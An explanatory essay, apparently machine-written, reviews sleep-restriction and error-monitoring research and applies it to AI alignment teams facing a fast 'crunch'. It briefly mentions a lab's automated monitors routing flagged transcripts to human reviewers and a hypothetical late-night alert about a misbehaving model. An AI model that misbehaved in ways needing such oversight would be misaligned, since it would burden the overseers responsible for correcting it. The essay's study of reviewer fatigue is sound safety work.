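# Sleep loss and overwork in long crises: how they impair judgment, and what this means for AI alignment teams

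## What are sleep loss and overwork, and why would an AI crunch bring them on?

Sleep loss means getting less sleep than one needs. Overwork means working hours long enough to cut into rest and recovery, even if one still sleeps enough. Both are common in long emergencies, and researchers have studied them for decades in laboratories, hospitals, armed forces and airlines. They may soon matter for AI alignment teams, the often small groups of people who try to make an AI system pursue intended goals and check whether it does. If AI systems were to improve very fast for some months, these teams would have to make irreversible decisions, such as whether to release a model or let it help train its successor. No study has measured fatigue and errors in an alignment team, so any claim about one is an inference from people in other jobs.

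The idea of preparing for such a period goes back to a 2021 post by Eli Tyre, who writes on AI risk. He called the period "final crunch time", meaning the last few months or years before AI transforms the world. Tyre had heard people say that most alignment work would happen then, because researchers would not have the relevant systems to work with until then. He took this as a premise, without defending it, and asked what people should do in advance. One of his answers was to find out how much rest makes them most productive. He warned that ambitious people tend to keep working past the point where another hour does harm, and that enormous stakes would make the temptation worse. He also thought it senseless to waste hours of that period through poor sleep. His evidence was little more than one researcher's impression that he worked better after two days off.

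A crunch is a period of months in which AI progress is very fast and most of the remaining alignment work has to be done. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, described how this might happen on the 80,000 Hours interview podcast in February 2026. She said that once AI does nearly all the AI research at a leading company, progress that would otherwise take a decade or more might happen in a year or two, or even in six months. She hopes people would use that time to direct AI labour towards safety, a plan that works only if the period lasts at least half a year or so. The length also matters for fatigue, because people might lose a night or two of sleep in a one-week crunch, but over six months or two years, short nights can become routine for a team.

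Some of the conditions are already in place. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report on them, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those went to a human reviewer. If those 50 are the cases that matter most, a reviewer's poor judgment on a single afternoon can have serious consequences. The same month, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that the pace was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). None of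 this is evidence of how well staff there sleep.

An AI crunch might lead people to sleep less. *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, an essay on leaving safety work until late, argues that researchers at that stage will be desperately short of time, since a rival may deploy a powerful system first if they hold back. That is a reason to work every hour available. *AGI Ruin*, a pessimistic essay on the alignment problem, stresses that aligning a sufficiently dangerous system has to work on the first critical try, without the unlimited retries of ordinary science. People who expect slower progress, with room to correct errors, do not accept that premise. Anyone who does accept it has a reason to want people thinking clearly when they make critical decisions, which conflicts with the pressure to work every hour.

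### Short nights, sleepless nights and other ways of being tired

Total sleep deprivation means going without any sleep for one or more nights. Sleep restriction means sleeping less than one needs, night after night. Chmiel and Nadobnik (2026), in *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, note that many researchers regard restriction as closer to how people lose sleep in ordinary life. A crunch lasting months would also mostly produce restriction, because people can't go that long without sleep. But much of the experimental evidence comes from total deprivation. Chmiel and Nadobnik's review of 82 brain-recording studies excluded experiments on partial sleep loss, and most of the participants were healthy young adults, often students. Applying such evidence to a forty-year-old in the tenth week of six-hour nights therefore takes some care.

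Sleep debt is the impairment that builds up over successive short nights. Researchers disagree about how short a night has to be to cause it. Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges (2003), in *Sleep debt*, cite evidence that healthy adults need about eight hours on average, and they suggest counting the debt as the hours a person has lost relative to their own daily need. The sleep researcher James Horne argued that people need only a "core" of each night's sleep to function and that the rest is optional. He first put the core at four to five hours, then raised it to six when newer experiments showed deficits accumulating at the lower figure. Both sides now expect someone who sleeps five hours a night to become increasingly impaired. They disagree about someone who sleeps six and a half, which is probably more common among busy professionals.

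People use "tired" for several conditions that need different remedies. Sleepiness is the tendency to fall asleep, and sleep relieves it. Mental fatigue comes from long effort at a demanding task. Even a well-rested person can have it by late afternoon, and a break or a change of task often helps. Burnout develops over months or years of unrelieved strain at work, and one good night's sleep will not cure it. It brings exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a sense of achieving little. A person in the fourth month of a crunch could have all three at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one caused a mistake.

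Acute stress is the body's short-lived response to a threat, and time pressure is having less time than a task requires. Either can lead someone who slept well to make bad decisions. An AI crunch would bring both along with fatigue, so a bad decision during a crunch does not show that the person who made it was tired.

### One researcher's day

Suppose a researcher on an alignment team normally sleeps from eleven at night until seven in the morning. Her alertness depends largely on sleep pressure and her circadian rhythm. Sleep pressure is the drive to sleep, which rises while she is awake and falls while she sleeps. Her circadian rhythm is the body's roughly 24-hour cycle, which lowers alertness at night however long she has slept. Alexander Borbély combined the two in 1982 in the two-process model. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces the model back to his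 experiments pitting the need for sleep against the body clock in animals. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews forty years of human experiments and finds that some results fit the model and others do not. The model is still good enough for following one person around the clock.

At seven her sleep pressure is at its lowest, but she has sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor performance that come just after waking. *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* reports an experiment that tested people repeatedly after they woke, in which the effect levelled off at about 35 minutes. Other experiments have found that it lasts anywhere from a few minutes to two hours. By mid-morning hers has worn off.

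Sleep pressure then climbs all day, though she hardly notices. *Postoperative cognitive dysfunction*, a medical review, describes a waking signal from the body clock that also strengthens through the day and peaks shortly before bedtime. This signal offsets the pressure for most of the day, so she can still feel alert enough at nine in the evening to start another experiment.

Around eleven, her body clock's alerting signal fades. If she works until three, she will have been awake for twenty hours, and her body clock will no longer be helping her stay alert. After four hours in bed, she starts the next day with some sleep pressure left over.

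That leftover pressure and sleep debt may not be the same thing. Van Dongen and colleagues restricted volunteers' sleep for two weeks and found that attention declined more in the groups that slept less, while brain-wave signs of sleep pressure did not differ between the groups. They recorded brain waves from only six people per group, so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is a reason not to judge how impaired people are by how strong their drive to sleep appears to be.

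Suppose an alert about a misbehaving model wakes her at 4 a.m., an hour after she went to bed. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, sleep inertia is worse when people wake from deep sleep, wake between about 3 and 5 a.m., or have slept too little beforehand. All three may well apply to her, and she has to decide within minutes whether to shut the system down.

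### How researchers measure it

The standard measure of sleep loss is the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), which David Dinges and John Powell described in 1985. A person watches a blank box on a screen for ten minutes. At random intervals of two to ten seconds, a millisecond counter starts running, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. A lapse is a response slower than half a second, or no response at all. Some researchers also count responses slower than three seconds, which they call behavioural microsleeps. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* explains that they do so because the person's eyes are very probably closed by then.

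*Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, an experiment on economic decisions, reports typical results. Volunteers took the test once when rested and once after a night without sleep. Their median reaction time rose by about a quarter, from 243 to 301 milliseconds. Their average number of lapses rose nearly fourteenfold, from 0.56 to 7.67, and some people did far worse than others. A sleepless person therefore responds almost normally most of the time but occasionally fails to respond promptly. Chmiel and Nadobnik describe this as instability, in which wakefulness becomes hard to sustain and alertness fluctuates from moment to moment. A colleague who watched such a person for only a minute or two could easily notice nothing wrong.

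Researchers interested in judgment use the PVT largely for practical reasons, even though pressing a button is very different from deciding whether a model is safe. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on sustained attention, the test has almost no learning curve. An experimenter can therefore give it to the same person every two hours for a fortnight without practice hiding a decline. By contrast, people get better at reasoning problems with repetition, which hides the effect of sleep loss, and a problem that someone has already solved no longer tests anything. Asking people how sleepy they feel is unreliable too, because after several short nights the feeling can level off while performance keeps falling. The PVT is also sensitive to sleep loss. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, which compared many kinds of task in the same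 people, both short nights and a sleepless night harmed sustained attention more than working memory or executive function (the ability to plan and to control one's own thinking).

If attention suffers most, as that last finding suggests, a bad PVT score may overstate how much a person's reasoning has suffered. In the experiment on economic decisions, the volunteers whose lapses had multiplied were as willing to take risks as when rested, and no more averse to losses, although they made their choices differently. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, a review of 17 studies on the ability to switch between tasks or rules, found a similar split. Eight of the studies reported an effect on flexibility. Six reported no decline in it, though other abilities such as alertness and processing speed got worse, and two reported some improvement.

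The PVT can also mislead by understating impairment. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, argue that lapses of attention do not explain some well-known failures of sleep-deprived people, such as losing track of a changing situation or persisting with a response that has stopped working. A sleep-deprived person could press the button promptly and still cling to a refuted idea, which would be more worrying for an alignment team than lapses of attention.

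A poor score on the PVT also doesn't show why a person did poorly. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* notes that reactions also slow with time spent on the task. *Differential effects of caffeine, acute aerobic exercise, and placebo on mental fatigue*, an experiment on tiredness from mental effort, used a five-minute version of the test as its main measure of that tiredness. It counted lapses from 400 milliseconds instead of 500, so its counts can't be compared directly with those from the ten-minute test.

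### From long hours to costly mistakes

The concern about sleep in a crunch depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: long hours cut sleep, short sleep impairs checking and judgment, and impaired judgment leads to serious mistakes.

Reports of long working hours at AI companies do not show that staff sleep less, because people may give up exercise, friends and weekends before they give up sleep. In 2003, Van Dongen and colleagues reported a wide belief that healthy people build up sleep debt mostly by choosing to sleep less so they can be awake longer. But that belief was about people in general, and nobody had derived it from how people sleep when they are on a deadline. If people on a deadline do protect their sleep, overwork could still harm them through mental fatigue or burnout, which an earlier bedtime would not repair.

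Whether short sleep impairs checking and judgment depends on the ability in question. Laboratory experiments leave little doubt that attention lapses more often as sleep gets shorter. Checking also requires error monitoring, which is detecting one's own mistakes and adjusting afterward. Judgment requires both weighing risks and changing one's mind when new evidence arrives (belief updating). The PVT is a poor guide to these other abilities, so experimenters have to test each one directly.

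The harm from a lapse of judgment depends on whether colleagues are alert enough to catch it. A tired researcher who misreads a plot loses only an afternoon if a rested colleague checks it the next morning. But if the colleague has also been sleeping five hours a night since spring, the mistake may go unnoticed and affect the decision about release.

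## How fast does performance fall, and how fast does it recover?

### Fourteen nights of short sleep

The best-known experiment on this question is a 2003 study by Van Dongen and colleagues. They brought 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 into a laboratory and randomly assigned 35 of them to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. The other 13, in a separate experiment, stayed awake for 88 hours, missing three nights of sleep. Everyone took tests every two hours while awake, including mental arithmetic, the PVT and a symbol-matching task that draws on working memory.

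People who spent eight hours in bed had hardly more lapses at the end of the fortnight than at the start. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, lapses rose throughout in an almost straight line. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a scheduling company's summary of the research, reports that after 14 nights the six-hour group did as badly on both PVT lapses and the symbol task as people who had missed one night of sleep. The four-hour group did as badly on those two tests as people who had missed two nights, but on arithmetic only as badly as people who had missed one.

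Spending six hours in bed each night impaired performance as much as one sleepless night, though many people quote the result as two. The misreading is easy to make because the paper's abstract gives a single figure of "up to 2 nights" for everyone who had six hours or less. A press release from the US National Institutes of Health, *Sustained Reduced Sleep Can Have Serious Consequences* (2003), gave an even higher figure of up to three days. An impairment equal to one sleepless night is still serious, since few managers would knowingly let someone who had been up all night approve the release of a model.

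The researchers assigned the short nights at random, so they could be fairly sure that short sleep caused the decline. The comparison with missed nights is weaker, because it compares the short sleepers with different people, all men, in a separate experiment, and each group had only 9 to 13 members. The volunteers also had no job to do and no caffeine, unlike almost anyone in a crunch.

The arithmetic scores show how practice can hide this kind of harm. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) reports that the eight-hour group improved steadily, the six-hour group improved less, and the four-hour group barely improved. No group's average score fell over the two weeks, so without the eight-hour group the researchers might have concluded that short sleep did no harm. The short sleepers still lagged after two recovery nights, which suggests that they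 had learned less, not just performed below their ability. It is unknown whether the same is true of learning something harder, such as a new method for inspecting a model.

### Does the decline level off?

In the same year, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues reported a different result from a similar experiment, in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*. They gave 66 people with commercial driving licences three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for seven nights, then gave everyone eight hours a night for three nights. The volunteers were mostly in their thirties and forties, older than Van Dongen's. Because of technical faults, only 56 of them had usable PVT data.

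The nine-hour group stayed at its starting level, while the three-hour group got steadily worse all week. In the five-hour and seven-hour groups, reactions slowed for a few days and then seemed to settle at a lower speed. Lapses rose in the five-hour group but not in the seven-hour group.

After three nights of eight hours, the three-hour and five-hour groups were still slower than at the start. The three-hour group improved a lot after the first of these nights and then stopped improving. The evidence that the seven-hour group also failed to recover is weak, because its members were significantly slower than at the start only on the last two recovery days and were never significantly slower than the nine-hour group.

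Belenky and colleagues concluded that the brain adapts to moderately short sleep by limiting how well it can perform, and that this limit lifts only slowly after normal sleep resumes. They estimated that people need about four hours of actual sleep a night for performance to stop falling and stay steady at the reduced level.

The two experiments agree that performance keeps declining when people spend four hours a night in bed. Belenky's estimate implies this because they sleep for less time than that. Both experiments also indicate that performance falls when people spend about six hours in bed, but Van Dongen's volunteers kept getting worse, while Belenky's results suggest that performance would level off. Belenky's groups had about 14 people each and the short nights lasted only a week, so a slow decline could easily have looked flat.

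### What the two-process model gets wrong

The two-process model offers a way to calculate what short nights should do. It treats sleep pressure, S, as a number between 0 and 1. While a person is awake, S climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly:

S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

While the person sleeps, S falls towards 0:

S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

Here S₀ is the pressure at the moment of waking up or falling asleep, and t is the number of hours since then. The constants 18.2 and 4.2, also in hours, are commonly used values. Pressure therefore falls several times faster in sleep than it builds up in waking. The circadian rhythm, C, is in its simplest form a wave that repeats every 24 hours:

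C = A × cos(2π(h − p)/24)

A is the size of the daily swing, h is the time of day, and p is the time when the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly, in the early evening. Van Dongen and Dinges describe alertness as roughly C minus S. That accounts well for why people who stay awake for several days perform worse each day, as S rises, and worse at night than in the daytime, because C falls.

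Suppose someone who always sleeps eight hours switches to six. Her sleep pressure on waking rises from about 0.09 to 0.16 after the first six-hour night and to just under 0.17 after the second. It then stays there, because higher pressure at bedtime also falls faster during the night. The model therefore predicts that she will be about as impaired on the third day as on the fourteenth, and that a single eight-hour night will bring her sleep pressure back to about 0.10, which is almost normal. But Van Dongen's volunteers kept getting worse for two weeks, and neither they nor Belenky's volunteers recovered in one night.

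The model does better at predicting sleep itself. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Long-term influence of sleep/wake history on the dynamic neurobehavioural response*, Banks, Jones and colleagues recorded the slow brain waves of deep sleep, a standard sign of sleep pressure, over two bouts of short nights. The model correctly predicted the waves but not the volunteers' PVT scores. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* (2025) likewise reports that young adults' sleep returned to its usual structure within one or two eight-hour nights, with little sign that the drive to sleep had built up.

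A process that changes more slowly than sleep pressure must therefore affect performance. One candidate involves adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during waking and makes people sleepy. Animal experiments suggest that sleep loss increases the number of adenosine receptors, which would make each further hour awake impair performance more. Banks and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it.

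### Counting excess hours awake

Van Dongen and colleagues had proposed a simpler explanation, that a person can stay awake for a certain number of hours each day without lasting harm, and that every hour beyond this limit adds to a running total. A limit of 15.84 hours fitted their data best, which implies that people need about 8.2 hours of sleep a day. With that limit, lapses in attention rose almost in proportion to the total, whether people lost sleep a few hours at a time or all at once.

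Someone who is awake for 18 hours a day exceeds the 15.84-hour limit by 2.16 hours, or about 30 hours over 14 days. At 20 hours awake, the daily excess is 4.16 hours and the 14-day total is about 58 hours.

The calculation uses time asleep, not time in bed. In a reply to a critic, Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) subtract 15.84 hours and the sleep measured by brain recordings from the 24 hours in a day. A person who spends six hours in bed but sleeps for five and a half is awake for 18.5 hours a day. Over 14 days, she accumulates about 37 excess hours, rather than the 30 that her time in bed would suggest.

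Missed nights add to the same total. A night without sleep adds no new allowance, so someone who misses one night and stays awake for 40 hours, until the next bedtime, has built up about 24 excess hours. After a second missed night, at 64 hours awake, the total is about 48. These totals are roughly comparable to the 30 and 58 excess hours from two weeks of six-hour and four-hour nights, which fits the finding that the six-hour nights did about as much harm as one missed night and the four-hour nights about as much as two.

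The rule fails for very short sleeps. Van Dongen and Dinges tested it on nine people who had two hours in bed each night, and these people did worse than it predicted. The researchers could make the numbers fit by assuming that such a short sleep allows only about four and a half hours of safe waking, in proportion to how little deep sleep it contains, but they chose that adjustment after seeing the data. The limit of 15.84 hours also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about three and a half hours, so it is not a reliable limit for any one person.

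### A deficit that appears late at night

Both of the 2003 experiments may have understated the harm, because their reported results came from tests during the day and evening. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance*, used a schedule that also showed what happened at night. For three weeks, nine volunteers lived in dim light without clocks on a "day" of almost 43 hours, with about 33 hours awake followed by ten hours in bed. This averaged only 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours. The body clock can't follow a 43-hour day, so it kept its own rhythm while the volunteers' waking hours drifted across every time of day and night. This let the researchers separate the effects of weeks of short sleep, hours awake and time of day.

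The table gives the median reaction time on the PVT, in milliseconds, for tests two hours and 30 hours after waking.

| Week | 2 hours awake | 30 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 667 |
| 2 | 278 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 291 | 2,013 |

Shortly after a long sleep, the volunteers seemed to have recovered, reacting no more slowly than eight men in an earlier experiment who had followed a 43-hour day with enough sleep. But by the second week, the volunteers' performance deteriorated almost three times as fast with each hour awake as it had in the first. The harm was concentrated when their body clocks stood at roughly 3 to 7 a.m. In the afternoon and early evening, they performed remarkably well even after many hours awake. Those eight men who had slept enough slowed by only about 30% between two and 26 hours awake.

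The finding matters for a team with people on call, although few people work 33 hours at a stretch and the study had only nine volunteers. A researcher who has slept badly for weeks might do good work after a long Saturday night's sleep, and her colleagues might conclude that she has caught up. If an incident then keeps her up until five in the morning, her performance could deteriorate much faster than a rested colleague's. This is an inference from reaction times, since Cohen and colleagues did not report on reasoning or judgment. Their results also suggest that Belenky's finding that performance levels off might not hold overnight, because Belenky tested people between nine in the morning and nine at night.

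### How long recovery takes

People recover quickly from a missed night of sleep. *The effects of one-night sleep deprivation and one-night recovery sleep* found that one night's sleep brought PVT scores back to normal in cyclists who had stayed awake for 25 hours. Even Van Dongen's volunteers, after 88 hours awake, were almost back to their starting level after two nights of seven hours in bed.

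Recovery from a run of short nights takes longer, even when the deficit is smaller. After two weeks of restricted sleep in Van Dongen's study, two nights with eight hours in bed cut lapses substantially but did not seem to eliminate them. Van Dongen and Dinges caution that these are group averages, so a few especially vulnerable people might account for the remaining lapses.

One long night of sleep is not enough for a full recovery either. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010) gave most of their 159 volunteers five nights with four hours in bed, roughly a bad working week, and then one night of anything from no sleep to ten hours in bed. A comparison group had ten hours in bed every night. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, a review by Guzzetti and Banks (2022), reports that more sleep on the recovery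 night helped, but even ten hours in bed did not fully restore attention or mood. The ability to stay awake and the speed of mental work recovered more readily, so a person who feels quick again may still be prone to lapses of attention.

In a 2023 experiment, Banks and colleagues tested how one longer or shorter night of sleep affects people who then return to short nights. Of the 70 adults, eight slept normally throughout, and the rest had five nights with four hours in bed, one night with between zero and 12 hours, and then five more four-hour nights. Twelve hours in bed did not bring attention back to normal, although people no longer felt sleepier than at the start. Once the short nights resumed, the benefit soon faded, and performance returned to roughly the path it had been on before. People who had not slept at all on the night in between also returned to roughly that path as their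 extra impairment faded. There were only 5 to 11 people at each length of sleep, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the groups. But the results suggest that a weekly lie-in will do little for someone who sleeps four hours on the other nights, and that an occasional bad night does little lasting harm to someone who usually sleeps enough.

Researchers still don't know how many good nights a full recovery takes. Three were too few in Belenky's experiment. *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods* (2021) followed people in their ordinary lives through ten days with 30% less sleep than they needed and then a week of recovery. By the end of that week, their average reaction time had returned to normal, but other measures, including brain responses and daily patterns of movement, had not.

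Guzzetti and Banks describe an experiment in which people spent either ten hours or their usual seven in bed each night for a week, then only three hours a night for the next week. The performance of those who had slept longer beforehand declined less and recovered faster. A team that expects a crunch could therefore benefit from starting it well rested, though nobody has tested how long the advantage lasts.

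### Some people suffer much more than others

People vary widely around these averages. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions. Some barely slowed down while others did very badly, and each person's results were similar each time. These consistent individual differences accounted for about two thirds of the variation in PVT performance. Spending six hours in bed each night instead of 12 during the week before one of the sessions had a much smaller effect.

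The differences between people also last. Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, retested people after gaps that averaged well over a year and sometimes exceeded five. Those who had coped well the first time generally coped well again, whether they had gone without sleep entirely or slept too little for several nights.

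A manager can't easily tell who is vulnerable to sleep loss. People's performance when rested explained less than a quarter of the differences between them after a sleepless night. Van Dongen and Dinges add that the people whose attention suffered most were not always those whose working memory suffered most. A researcher who thinks she copes well with short nights may therefore be right about her reaction times but wrong about other abilities. Her experience would also be a poor guide to how much sleep her colleagues need.

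### Weeks of evidence for a crunch of months

These experiments restricted sleep for between five nights and three weeks, far less than a crunch of six months or more. Some experiments in the 1970s lasted longer. Webb and Agnew (1974) restricted volunteers to about five and a half hours of sleep a night for 60 days, and Friedman and colleagues (1977) gradually shortened people's sleep over roughly six to eight months. Both predate the PVT, so their results are hard to compare with those of the later experiments.

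Extending the excess-wakefulness rule to months gives absurd results. Someone awake for 18 hours a day would build up about 390 excess hours in six months, which under the rule is equivalent to nearly 17 days without any sleep. Many people sleep six hours a night for years and still hold jobs, so the decline must slow at some point. In Cohen's study, volunteers' reactions after 30 hours awake slowed enormously between the first week and the second but hardly changed in the third. This is only a hint that the decline slows after the second week, because the study had just nine people on a very unusual schedule.

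If performance levels off, it could settle at a mild deficit, as in Belenky's seven-hour group. It could also settle at something worse, since Van Dongen's six-hour group was as impaired after two weeks as people are after a missed night, and its lapses were still rising. The existing experiments can't show which outcome to expect for a team that plans to sleep six hours a night from spring to autumn.

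## Do tired people catch mistakes, including their own?

The experiments described so far mostly counted slow or missed responses, not whether people noticed their mistakes. Researchers have closely studied how people notice their own mistakes, recording their brain activity as they press a wrong button. They know less about how well tired people check someone else's work. That probably matters more to an alignment team, because much of its job is finding faults in systems that other people and other AI models have built.

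### What happens after a wrong button press

Suppose a volunteer has to press the left button for a yellow light and the right button for a blue one. She has to answer within a fraction of a second, so she sometimes presses the wrong one. Electrodes on her scalp record her brain's electrical activity, and researchers average the recordings from many mistakes to isolate the brain's response to making one.

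*Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) describes what these recordings show. About 35 milliseconds after the muscle of the wrong thumb starts to contract, and before the button registers the press, a negative voltage starts to build. This error-related negativity (ERN) peaks within about a tenth of a second of the press and appears whether or not she notices the mistake. A second signal, the error positivity (Pe), follows 200 to 400 milliseconds after the press. It is larger when she notices the mistake, and sometimes appears only then, so researchers treat it as a sign of awareness.

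She may then correct herself. In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues describe, people corrected a wrong press after 179 milliseconds on average, less than half the time they took to respond correctly to the original signal. That is too fast for them to have checked the screen again and started over, so they must have relied on an internal signal. She will probably also respond more slowly on the next trial, partly out of caution and partly because the mistake distracted her. People are sometimes less accurate just after an error.

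People also stop many mistakes before anyone could see them. Muscle recordings show that the wrong thumb sometimes twitches, too weakly to press its button, just before the correct thumb responds. People notice only about a third of these near misses. A person's error rate depends on both how often they start a wrong movement and how often they stop it. In one experiment, people stopped 93% of their wrong movements when told to be accurate, but as few as 71% when told to be fast.

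### Weaker signals after sleep loss

Sleep loss often weakens both brain signals, the ERN and the Pe. *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring* (Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues, 2021) pooled seven experiments and found that both were smaller on average after sleep loss. Results varied between individual experiments. Six of the ten that measured the ERN found a reduction, as did five of the nine that measured the Pe, and one found a larger Pe. *Subtle Effects of Sleepiness on Electrocortical Indices of Attentional Resources*, a thesis, reports two datasets in which sleep loss reduced the Pe but not the ERN. Another thesis, *Frontal Lobe Function and Performance Monitoring following Total Sleep Deprivation*, suggests that results may conflict because experiments differ in their tasks, sample sizes and amount of sleep lost.

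Chmiel and Nadobnik, whose review covers only total sleep deprivation, also consider the evidence for a weaker ERN strong and the results for the Pe more variable. They found a similar pattern in other brain responses: after a sleepless night, the first response to a sight or sound often changed little, while later responses, which reflect how people evaluate it, were more consistently weaker or slower. A tired reviewer might therefore see a strange line in a log as clearly as ever but evaluate it less well, though this is a guess because the experiments used simple laboratory tasks.

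In a 2005 experiment by Tsai and colleagues, included in Boardman's review, volunteers did a flanker task, responding to the symbol in the middle of a row and ignoring the symbols on either side. After sleep deprivation, their brain responses to mistakes (the ERN and Pe) were smaller but not delayed. They were also less accurate on the trial after a mistake.

The brain signal, the ERN, can also weaken while accuracy still looks normal. Ramdani and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep deprivation affects the sensitivity of proactive and reactive action monitoring*, tested people after a normal night and again after 26 hours awake. The volunteers had to choose which hand to respond with and ignore which side of the screen the cue appeared on. According to Vidal and colleagues, sleepless volunteers made more mistakes than when rested only if the cue appeared on the side opposite the correct hand. Their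 ERN was weaker on both kinds of trial, so a manager who looked only at their scores on the easier, same-side trials would have missed the effect.

Long work can have a similar effect without sleep loss. In an experiment by Boksem and colleagues, summarised by Vidal and colleagues, people had half a second to correct a wrong response. They corrected 73% of their mistakes when fresh but only 39% once mentally fatigued, and their ERN shrank to about a quarter of its earlier size. Offering them money restored their speed but did not lower their error rate, and their ERN recovered only slightly. *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports a weaker ERN in people who had just spent an hour on the PVT than in a fresh group, although the two groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Overwork might therefore weaken error monitoring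 even in a team that sleeps enough, and a strong sense of purpose might not prevent it.

### Do people notice fewer of their own mistakes?

A weaker brain signal doesn't prove that someone misses more mistakes, because the average signal can also shrink when its timing varies more from one mistake to the next. According to Boardman's review, none of the error-monitoring experiments it covered had directly tested whether people knew when they had made a mistake. Hsieh and colleagues found some indirect evidence in two experiments, where people corrected fewer of their mistakes after a sleepless night, though in one experiment this was true only of the harder trials.

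Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024) measured awareness of mistakes directly in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*. Fourteen people who went without sleep were as aware of their mistakes as when rested, and neither brain signal changed. But in a separate experiment with 27 people, sleep restriction made them notice fewer of their mistakes and take longer to notice them. Their Pe signal was also weaker.

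It would be odd if short nights did more harm than a night of no sleep. Fourteen people may have been too few to reveal an effect of the sleepless night. Having to report mistakes may also make people watch themselves more closely, as Boardman's earlier review had warned. Still, the result for short nights matters more for a crunch, and two other studies fit it. In a 2019 experiment by Gossard and colleagues, 18 people had weaker ERN and Pe signals after nine nights of four hours' sleep. *The relationship between naturalistic sleep variation* tracked the movement of 60 students for a week and found less efficient error monitoring in those who averaged under seven hours of sleep a night. Nobody had assigned those students to sleep less, so something else about them could explain the difference.

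All of these experiments concern slips, in which a person knows the right response but makes the wrong one. Her brain can detect a slip because what she did differs from what she meant to do. If a researcher trusts a safety test that doesn't measure what she thinks it does, she has still done what she meant to do, so she will find the mistake only if she questions her reasoning. The ERN experiments provide little evidence about whether a tired person will do that, because it depends more on belief updating than on detecting slips.

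### Writing code after a sleepless night

*Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018), the experiment closest to the work of an AI company, tested 45 computer science students in Italy on a 90-minute programming task at nine in the morning. Twenty-three had agreed to stay awake the night before, and the other 22 had slept normally. The students had to use test-first development, which means writing an automated check before writing the code that has to pass it.

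The sleepless students' programs were only half as good, measured by how correctly they worked. They also seemed less engaged and less able to follow the test-first method, which takes discipline. Yet they fixed more syntax mistakes than the rested students did, such as missing brackets, which programming tools usually point out. The number of fixes someone makes is therefore a poor sign of how carefully she is checking.

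The halving is probably not a reliable estimate for professional engineers. The participants were novices, and they chose whether to stay up, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also used PVT scores to check who had really gone without sleep, and kept only 15 of the 23. This may have removed some people who stayed awake but coped well, which would exaggerate the effect. The students wrote code, but an alignment team also has to review code written by other people or by AI models.

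Reviewing often means working through a series of steps without losing one's place. In an experiment on this ability, reported by Physician's Weekly, people tested in the evening made errors about 15% of the time after an interruption. The next morning, the rate was about 30% for those who had not slept and roughly unchanged for those who had. A reviewer who has not slept and answers a message halfway through a checklist may therefore be more likely to skip a step.

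### Checking a machine's diagnosis

People who use an automated tool can also make mistakes by accepting its answer without checking it. Sleep loss might make this more likely, because checking takes effort. In earlier experiments with simulated control rooms, people who had missed a night's sleep still diagnosed faults well but gathered information in less demanding ways.

An experiment in Berlin found the opposite. In it, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that developed faults. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and for half of the students it also carried out the repair once they approved it. Each student did one session in the daytime and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

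The students checked the aid more carefully at night than in the daytime and were less prone to trust it blindly. They identified faults just as accurately, though they tended to take longer. Their extra care made them do worse on two side tasks, and they were at greater risk of doing badly when they had to go back to working without the aid.

This is good evidence that tired people do not always become careless, but the conditions favoured the students. They had lost only one night's sleep, and their average reaction time on the PVT had risen slightly, from 293 to 309 milliseconds. An alarm alerted them whenever something was wrong, and they had learned which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis. At Anthropic, the few transcripts that reach a human reviewer have likewise already set off an automated monitor. The Berlin result gives some reason to hope that a tired reviewer would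 take those cases seriously. It is not evidence about problems that no monitor has flagged, or about reviewers in their third month of short nights.

### Do people know how impaired they are?

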